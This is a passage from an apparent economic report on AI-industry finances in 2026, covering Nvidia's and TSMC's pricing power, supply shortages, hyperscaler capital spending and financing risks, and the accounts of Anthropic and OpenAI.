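Nvidia's first advantage is that its systems do more work with a limited supply of electricity. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in August that a data centre using one gigawatt of power cost about $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion could go to Nvidia. The other $20 billion pays for things such as the building and cooling. If a rival's equipment did 20% less work with the same power, a buyer who would pay $60 billion for a data centre with Nvidia's equipment should pay only $48 billion for one with the rival's. These other costs would still be $20 billion, so the rival could charge at most $28 billion for its equipment. Its price would have to be at least 30% lower than Nvidia's to make up for doing 20% less work.

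The second advantage is CUDA, the software that Nvidia launched in 2006 for programming its chips. Engineers have spent years writing and tuning programs for it, and a company that changes chips has to adapt and retest them. CUDA also lets a data centre switch between training and inference, and between different customers' models. Nvidia argues that this makes its chips easier to rent out and to borrow against. In Teece's terms, CUDA is a specialised complementary asset that Nvidia owns. It matters most to smaller customers, which can't afford to design chips or rewrite much software. Companies other than the largest cloud firms bought 45% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to July. Coding agents may weaken this advantage by making it cheaper to move programs to other chips.

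Nvidia also reserves manufacturing capacity years in advance. Chip factories take years to build, and suppliers prefer customers who can promise large orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* describes this as a strategy that denies rivals enough capacity. Wccftech's *Hyperscalers Are ‘Scratching Their Heads’ with Rising Memory Costs* reports SemiAnalysis research finding that memory makers also give Nvidia better prices and supply than they give its competitors. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, a newcomer can't get similar contracts in any reasonable time, so the contracts create the kind of lock-in that model developers lack. But Google and Amazon have secured capacity too.

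### The companies that supply Nvidia

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. In the quarter to September 2026, it made a net profit of NT$763 billion (about $24 billion) on revenue of $46.7 billion (Nordqvist 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), a net margin of 51%. Its gross margin was 66.4%, and *台积电法说会* (张), an account of TSMC's October call with analysts, gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as 65–67%. Unlike Nvidia, TSMC has to build the factories, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion on them and other equipment in 2026, so more of its profit than of Nvidia's is an ordinary return on capital.

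The worst shortage is of capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) production lines. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their main AI chips to these lines, which previously made mostly phone and computer processors. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of the lines' output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't simply install more machines, because it has run out of suitable factory space.

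AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less ordinary memory for phones and computers. Borecraft's *Cloud giants have pre-booked the memory market into 2028* reports that the contract price of ordinary memory rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and that the research firm TrendForce projected a further rise of 58–63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months.

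Memory makers' profits swing widely. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when the industry had too much capacity. In 2025 its operating profit was 49% of revenue, before most of these price rises. Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026 ordinary memory had become about as profitable as the high-bandwidth kind, so chip designers will probably have to pay more to get memory makers to produce the high-bandwidth memory AI needs.

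ASML, a Dutch supplier to TSMC, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its gross margin was about 53% in 2025, well below those of TSMC and Nvidia. A sole supplier may have limited power over prices if it has only a few large customers and they can wait to buy. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's newest type of machine until 2030, when it expects the machine to be affordable enough for mass production.

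### Why Nvidia and TSMC ration supply

In August, customers' plans implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, which ends in January 2028. Nvidia forecast growth of only 70%, because it couldn't get enough components, and raised the forecast to 75% in November. A textbook monopolist would raise its price until customers wanted only what it could supply.

Nvidia could be giving up roughly $106 billion in revenue by not raising its prices. Its revenue this year should be about $424 billion, so growth of 75% would bring in $741 billion and a doubling would bring in $847 billion. If customers would spend $847 billion whatever the price, Nvidia could charge 14% more for the same number of chips and earn the extra $106 billion. The true figure may be lower, because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

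TSMC appears to hold back even more on price. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, about 109,000 of its 3-nanometre wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, could supply 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin processors. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 a wafer, or about $3,100 per processor. Nvidia's figures for a planned site in Ohio imply that it will receive about $113,000 per processor, including the networking and other equipment sold with it. TSMC also charges for packaging and for other chips in the system, but doubling the wafer price would add only about 3% to the cost of Nvidia's equipment.

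Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC keep prices down to increase usage and collect more revenue later. This explains only part of the behaviour. Factory capacity limits the number of chips, so lower prices can't put more of them into use this year, though they can encourage customers to plan larger projects for later years. Lower prices also spread the chips among more customers and give those customers less reason to look elsewhere. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that he did not want to leave business to others. Auctioning the chips would favour the richest buyers, several of which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

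Nvidia and TSMC charge less than they could, but not all of the savings reach the people who use AI. Chiam and colleagues reported that the price of renting Nvidia's chips at short notice was rising, even for chips almost two generations old. A data-centre owner that bought chips at the contract price can rent them out at the market price and keep the difference, although it must recover their cost before they become obsolete.

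### Competition from in-house chips and AMD

Nvidia's high margin gives its customers a strong reason to replace its chips with their own. For every $10 billion of equipment a cloud company buys, Nvidia spends about $2.5 billion on manufacturing and components. Even if the cloud company's own chips cost twice as much to make for the same amount of work, the company would save $5 billion before design costs. Those costs are largely fixed, so only very large buyers can justify them.

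Google has gone furthest in making its own chips. Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in shipments of its processors in 2026, partly to supply Anthropic. They also expected large-scale production of Amazon's Trainium3 in the second half of the year. Meta makes its own chips in smaller numbers, and OpenAI announced a chip called Jalapeño in August. Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference, for a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for any task and in any cloud.

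So far, in-house chips have not reduced Nvidia's sales. Its revenue from the largest cloud companies doubled in a year, to $48.7 billion in the quarter to July. Amazon agreed to install another two million Nvidia processors by mid-2028, despite having its own Trainium chips. But buyers who can't get enough chips will take both kinds, so these sales don't show that Nvidia would win the same orders without a shortage. Its margin after supply catches up would be a better test.

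For smaller buyers, AMD sells the closest alternative to Nvidia's chips, but its gross margin was only about 50% in 2025. That year it offered OpenAI the right to acquire about 10% of AMD's shares almost for free in order to win a large order. AMD, Google and Amazon need TSMC's newest production lines and the same scarce memory as Nvidia, so they could take a large part of Nvidia's rent without reducing the profits of TSMC or the memory makers.

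### New factories

More factories will eventually ease the shortage. TSMC plans 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, 张 reports. Its second plant in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. But Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to Yicai (2026).

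TSMC owns most of this new capacity, so it can decide how quickly the shortage ends. It was slow to expand, and its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, three years into the AI boom. Its caution makes sense because chip factories, like fibre-optic networks, are very expensive whether or not anyone uses them. A competitor would have less reason to protect TSMC's prices. Samsung has won orders from Tesla and some work for Nvidia's data-centre business, and Intel has the American government's support, but TSMC still has a clear technical lead over both. Elon Musk's companies are planning a factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing a partnership with them, but insists on running any shared plant itself.

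### What Nvidia would owe if orders fell

The contracts that secure Nvidia's supply would become a burden in a slump. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to Jon Peddie Research. They had reached $390 billion by November, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Commitments to customers bring the total to $540 billion.

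Nvidia spent about $29 billion on manufacturing and components in the October quarter, and it has committed to buy $390 billion worth. If sales grow as forecast, it will use that amount in about two years. If sales fell to half the October quarter's level, the commitments would cover more than six years of production. Nvidia would then have to accept parts it couldn't use, resell them when prices were low, or pay to cancel. Tom's Hardware reports that Huang, who resigned in November, had apparently begun to doubt whether this strategy could last.

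Cisco, which sold networking equipment to internet companies, faced the same problem in 2001. It had ordered components heavily to meet demand. Then its sales fell by 30% in one quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Nvidia could absorb a much larger loss. Writing off a third of its supply commitments would cost $130 billion, less than two quarters of operating profit at the current rate. But profit would fall in a slump, and Nvidia has helped to finance some of its customers, so it could lose sales, inventory and investments at the same time.

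### How long a bottleneck can last

Suppliers earn excess profits from a bottleneck only while buyers can't get around it, and high prices encourage people to find a way. The AI industry has already been through several bottlenecks. Chiam and colleagues describe earlier shortages of chip packaging and power, and report that the packaging shortage was easing by March 2026. TrendForce expects the memory shortage to last through 2028, but the three memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity after a boom.

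Other bottlenecks can't be removed quickly with money alone, because they depend on knowledge that rivals struggle to reproduce. Intel kept gross margins of roughly 50–65% for most of the three decades to 2021, although everyone in the industry knew how profitable its processors were. After Intel fell behind TSMC in manufacturing, its gross margin dropped to about 33% in 2024.

Nvidia has some of Intel's strengths, and it releases new chips so often that a rival may finish copying one generation just as the next arrives. But its largest customers can design their own processors and cannot yet manufacture them, so TSMC's profits, though smaller today, look likely to last longer than Nvidia's.

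## The data centres of 2023 to 2026: what the spending has to earn

Nvidia collects its money when it delivers its chips, but the companies that install them in data centres have to earn back the cost over several years, from customers whose future spending is hard to predict.

### Spending, sales and cash

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their accounts in *Follow the CAPEX* and finds that their combined capital spending reached $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

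| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | 0.5% |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 (companies' forecasts) | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's projection) | about $1 trillion | 3% |

None of the companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. The GDP column gives only a rough sense of scale, because the companies spend part of the money abroad and part of it on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest went on things like warehouses.

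Cloud sales are growing quickly too. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $33.0 billion and an operating margin of 35%, and Google's had revenue of $15.2 billion and a margin of 24%. Over the following year, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

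Yet the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after they have run their businesses and paid for new assets, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The data centres could still be profitable, because a company pays for a building at the start and collects income from it for decades. But if spending keeps growing at this rate, the companies will have to borrow much more of the money.

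### The yearly charge

An outlay is easier to judge as a yearly cost, in the way that a mortgage turns the price of a house into equal payments. If a company spends K on an asset that lasts L years, and its investors want a return of r, the asset has to earn:

yearly charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

For $700 billion at a return of 10%, the charge is about $185 billion a year if the assets last five years and $74 billion if they last 30. The charge is higher for the shorter life because the company has to recover an average of $140 billion of its outlay each year, on top of the return, compared with $23 billion over 30 years.

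Data centres contain both kinds of asset. Google said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which it expects to use for seven to 40 years. The table applies this split to $700 billion and assumes that the buildings, with their power and cooling, last 30 years.

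| Life of the equipment | Yearly charge on $455 billion of equipment | Yearly charge on $245 billion of buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $183 billion | $26 billion | $209 billion |
| 5 years | $120 billion | $26 billion | $146 billion |
| 6 years | $104 billion | $26 billion | $130 billion |
| 8 years | $85 billion | $26 billion | $111 billion |

Electricity adds little to the cost. At Huang's figure of $60 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, $700 billion would buy almost 12 gigawatts. Powering all of it day and night at $70 a megawatt-hour would cost about $7 billion a year. Most of the money is therefore spent by the time a data centre opens, so the owner will keep it running even at prices far too low to repay the outlay, as the fibre companies did.

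The charges also add up from year to year. The four companies' spending from 2023 to 2026 comes to about $1.5 trillion, which would have to earn almost $290 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years. Some of that spending would have happened without AI, so counting only the amount above the 2023 level lowers the charge to about $175 billion a year. Spending a further trillion dollars in 2027 would add nearly $190 billion a year to the charge.

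Google is the best evidence that revenue can keep up with the spending. It spent about $160 billion in the year to September 2026, which has to earn roughly $30 billion a year. Over the same period, its quarterly cloud revenue rose by more than $15 billion, equivalent to more than $60 billion a year. Some of the extra revenue pays for staff and electricity, and Google uses many of its servers for its own products, but that still leaves a considerable margin.

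Meta's spending is harder to justify, because it earns most of its money from advertising. It told investors that its AI model, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, and says Muse will be profitable after that, once its revenue has grown.

### How long chips stay useful

Chips often become uneconomic before they break. In 2024 Meta reported that while it was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the processors having a fault each year, though many faults don't destroy the chip.

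Companies disagree about how long their servers will remain useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years was realistic, and that the large technology companies were overstating their profits. Spreading the cost of $455 billion of equipment evenly over three years instead of six increases the annual charge against profit from $76 billion to $152 billion.

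Rental prices have so far supported the longer estimates. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that rents were rising in 2026 for older chips, including Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came out in 2022. If Burry were right, many of those chips should already have been close to worthless. But these prices come from a period of shortage. Once chip makers can meet demand, old chips will have to compete with new ones that do the same work for less.

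The formula above assumes that an asset earns the same amount every year. If competition from better chips cut the income from the $455 billion of equipment by 25% a year, the equipment would have to earn $177 billion in the first year, rather than $104 billion, to return 10% over six years. By the sixth year it would earn only $42 billion. Owners in that position have to make most of their money early, so the length of the shortage matters a great deal to them.

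A shortage of electricity can shorten the time a chip stays in use. If a site can't get more power, its owner may replace a chip that still works, because a new one could do several times as much work with the same electricity. Where power is plentiful, the old chip can keep handling simple requests as long as they bring in more than its running costs.

### Cahn's $600 billion question

David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known comparison between AI spending and revenue in June 2024. He expected Nvidia to be selling data-centre chips at a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled this to include the other costs of a data centre, and doubled it again so that the companies using the computing power could earn a gross margin of 50%. This meant AI would have to bring in $600 billion a year. Even with generous guesses about the large technology companies'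 AI revenue, Cahn found a shortfall of $500 billion.

Nvidia's data-centre sales are now running at about $430 billion a year, so the same calculation gives $1.7 trillion. Huang's figures suggest that Nvidia's equipment can make up two-thirds of a data centre's cost instead of half, which would lower the result to $1.3 trillion.

Revenue from AI models has grown even faster than this. OpenAI's revenue was $3.4 billion a year when Cahn wrote, far more than any other AI start-up's. Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). But revenue started so low that the gap in dollars has almost certainly widened.

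Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole lives, but he compared it with a single year's revenue. Spread over six years, $1.3 trillion is about $215 billion a year, which the AI industry could plausibly reach. But each new year's chips need their own revenue on top of that, and so far companies have bought more every year.

### Who carries the risk

When the large cloud companies paid for data centres out of profits, their shareholders carried most of the risk. Lenders now carry more of it. The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Federal Reserve, which also counts other borrowers, found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing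 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

Much of the financing for data centres doesn't appear as debt in the accounts of the companies that will use them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, gives the example of Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre that Meta is developing in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture that is building it, and Meta owns 20%. The venture sold bonds with a yield of 6.58% and will repay them with the rent Meta pays for the finished site. American accounting rules don't require Meta to record the lease as a liability until the site goes into use.

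Meta can leave after a few years, but if it does and the site has lost too much of its value, it has promised to compensate investors up to a limit. It therefore keeps part of the risk it seems to have passed on.

Three central banks tried to add up such commitments in November 2026.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom | Leases that have not started, contracts to buy, guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
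| European Central Bank (ECB) | The same seven and Anthropic | Off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | Off-balance-sheet commitments and existing debt | Just over $4 trillion |

The Bank of England's figure comes from Faisal (2026), *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Anthropic's spending commitments may explain much of the difference between the other two totals, since its prospectus later listed about $900 billion of them. But some of those commitments were more recent, and the Federal Reserve and the ECB also used different methods.

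The companies will receive buildings, chips and electricity in return for the money in these totals, and many of the payments are years away, so the totals are not losses, or even debts in the ordinary sense. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%. Totals like the ECB's can also count the same computing power twice, once when a model developer promises to rent it and again when a cloud company orders the chips to provide it.

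The commitments are still dangerous because many of them are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer has to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. At the end of September, Google had promised $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The total is about two years of its revenue.

If AI revenue disappoints, the losses would reach well beyond the technology companies. Bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds (which lend investors' money outside the banking system) hold the riskier parts of data-centre developers' debt. The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that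 trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats direct losses at euro-area banks as a smaller concern than the banks' links to other lenders and investors.

### A circular deal, step by step

Financing is circular when suppliers invest in their own customers. A deal that accompanied Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shows how the money can move:

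1. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC agree to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares.
2. Anthropic adds the cash to its other funds. It has to pay $70.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in the year from the end of September.
3. Cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, receive part of that money and record it as revenue.
4. They buy more chips from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which in turn pay TSMC for manufacturing and companies such as Micron for memory. All of these suppliers record revenue too.
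5. If Anthropic's share price rises, the investors can also report a gain on their shares.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day. If the suppliers also paid $83, they had already gained about $9 billion on paper. The ECB points out that Google and Amazon have been reporting similar gains on earlier stakes in Anthropic, which raises their reported profits without any extra sales.

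The suppliers' $26 billion would cover more than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the year. But Anthropic raised about three times as much from the public, and its customers paid it $33.2 billion in nine months. The suppliers' money therefore makes demand look stronger than it is, but doesn't create most of that demand. The ECB's warning that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge" seems about right.

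Suppliers also support their customers with guarantees. Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of obligations at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. The guarantee starts as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. The Federal Reserve found that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers have pledged as collateral. These guarantees make loans easier to get, but a fall in chip prices would hurt the chip maker through both lower sales and payments to lenders.

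### Demand today and commitments for years

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and the growth of cloud revenue supports this. Unlike the fibre carriers, the large cloud companies also have other profitable businesses. Google's search business alone had revenue of $63.4 billion in the third quarter. These companies could survive several bad years in AI that would bankrupt a firm that had only data centres.

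But those other businesses may be getting weaker. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. Some investors fear that people are asking AI instead of searching, which would mean AI is damaging the business that pays for Google's data centres. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after reporting these results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

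The excess demand is also less secure than it looks, because much of it comes from a few model developers that depend on investors. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future cloud and software sales, about 45% of it from OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose the revenue but still owe the rent on the data centres.

Suppose a cloud company has fixed yearly costs of $130 billion and revenue of $160 billion, which leaves a profit of $30 billion. If revenue falls by a quarter, to $120 billion, the company loses $10 billion a year and can't cut its costs until its contracts run out. The ECB expects that after such a disappointment, the hidden commitments would gradually appear on balance sheets as debt and companies' credit ratings would fall.

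### Why build before the customers arrive

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A company with too many servers can use them for its other services or slow its purchases until demand catches up, while one with too few has to turn customers away and may not get them back. Jassy says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage and computing, so losing an AI customer could cost Amazon other sales.

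Suitable sites and electricity are harder to get quickly than chips. A large new grid connection can take years, so a company that reserved one early can open a data centre while its rivals are still waiting. The site also keeps its value through several generations of chips.

This argument supports buying sites early much more strongly than buying chips early. Nvidia's equipment accounts for up to $40 billion of Huang's $60 billion. If the building lasts 30 years and the chips last six, leaving the finished building unused for a year costs about $2 billion if it is empty and more than $11 billion if it is full of idle chips. A cautious company would therefore secure the land and power first and order chips only as customers signed up.

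The large cloud companies can't follow this strategy fully, because chips are scarce as well and suppliers favour customers who commit years ahead. If the cloud companies all order early, they could end up with too much capacity at the same time, as the fibre companies did. A company that waited could then buy chips cheaply or rent space in a half-empty data centre, though it would have missed the years when prices were highest.

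## Anthropic and OpenAI: what the model developers keep

Much of the demand for new data centres comes from two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Anthropic roughly breaks even, while OpenAI spends about twice what it earns.

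### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The table uses prospectus figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, with the first quarter's costs and loss calculated from the totals.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating profit |
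|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, its sales covered the cost of both training new models and running existing ones, leaving an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue.

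The loss in the third quarter had two main causes. About half of the compute bill, $5 billion, went on short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic much more than long-term ones, so the data-centre owners kept some of the gain from its growth. Anthropic also recorded a charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this was not a cash payment. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

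### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion

Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was about $0.7 billion, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. Most of the difference came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into shares currently worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the note is worth $3 billion. The company then records the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash and investors think its business is worth more. Once the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

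Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's notes and similar instruments rose in value by about $72 billion in the first half, which accounts for 90% of the net loss. They rose by another $22 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and considers the notes effectively converted already.

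The charge reflects a real transfer between investors. In the example, the lender gets shares worth $3 billion for $1 billion, so the other shareholders own less of the company. But the transfer doesn't affect whether selling AI is profitable.

### OpenAI's accounts

Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) lists the main items in those accounts.

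| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running the models | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Other costs | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion is the best guide to its business in 2025, but news reports give several other figures for that year's loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the net loss at $60.4 billion, which includes about $40 billion of charges outside normal operations, mostly for the rising value of investors' claims. The more common figure of $38.5 billion is the loss attributable to OpenAI itself, and the rest of the $60.4 billion probably fell to outside investors in its for-profit arm. TechSpot says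 the loss was about $8 billion without a one-time charge, but that is hard to reconcile with the operating loss.

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably because the adjusted figure leaves out items such as pay in shares. By the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

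OpenAI's growth then stalled, with annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. That was 20% below plan, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

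Anthropic's lead in revenue is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through the large cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales and Anthropic counted only its own share, its third-quarter revenue would be about $15.3 billion, still about 50% more than OpenAI's.

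### The economics of a model

A developer has to recover the fixed cost of training a model from the revenue left after the cost of running each request, and it has little time to do so. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Customers also move between developers. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to some unpopular Anthropic models and a strong one from OpenAI. A few months later, OpenAI's sales stalled after a disappointing release.

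A developer can lose money even if every model it sells is profitable. Suppose model A costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $2 billion to run, so it earns back twice its training cost. But in the same year the developer spends $3 billion training model B, so it loses $1 billion overall. If each model costs three times as much as the last and brings in three times as much, the losses grow too.

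| Year | Revenue | Running cost | Training the next model | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1 billion (A) | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion (A) | $2 billion | $3 billion (B) | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion (B) | $6 billion | $9 billion (C) | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $36 billion (C) | $18 billion | $27 billion (D) | −$9 billion |
| 5, if training costs stop rising | $108 billion (D) | $54 billion | $27 billion (E) | $27 billion |

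Let m be what a model earns after running costs, as a multiple of its training cost, and let g be the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next. Then:

company's profit in a year = (m − g) × training cost of the model on sale

In the example, m is 2, so the company loses money while g is 3 and makes a profit once g falls to 1. The result is very sensitive to prices. If competition cut prices by 25%, model A would bring in $3 billion instead of $4 billion. That would lower m from 2 to 1, so each model would only just repay its training cost.

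OpenAI's accounts don't fit well with this explanation, which developers often give for their losses. In 2025 OpenAI had $5.6 billion left after the cost of revenue, but it had spent $7.8 billion on research and development the year before. By this rough measure m was about 0.7, so its models had not earned back the cost of the research behind them, even before counting marketing costs.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a January 2026 analysis of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimated that about half of OpenAI's revenue was left after the cost of running its models. But OpenAI had probably spent more on research and development in the four months before the release than it earned in gross profit over the next four. Both comparisons may slightly understate the models' profitability, because research for one model can also help later ones. Epoch AI had found earlier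 that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

Anthropic's second quarter shows that a developer can pay for its next models out of current sales. It is less clear whether a developer could ever slow its spending and collect the profit, as in year 5 of the example. Lorica warns that cutting research might raise margins for a while but give competitors an opening. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

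### Commitments that run to 2045

Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute. Smaller totals in the press come from earlier filings or narrower counts. For example, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and reports that 70% of that amount is non-cancelable.

Anthropic's commitments through the end of 2030 come to $451.6 billion, about half of the $900.9 billion total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $106 billion a year. To keep compute spending from taking a larger share of revenue than in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter rate.

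Anthropic's customers have promised far less. At the end of September they had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, and Lorica notes that many large customers can cut their spending at any time. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83, which raised another $79 billion before fees, and its suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Together these would cover the promised payments for about two years, even with no revenue.

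OpenAI publishes no comparable total. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that included both contracts and plans. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft alone came to about $280 billion in January 2026.

### The share of GDP

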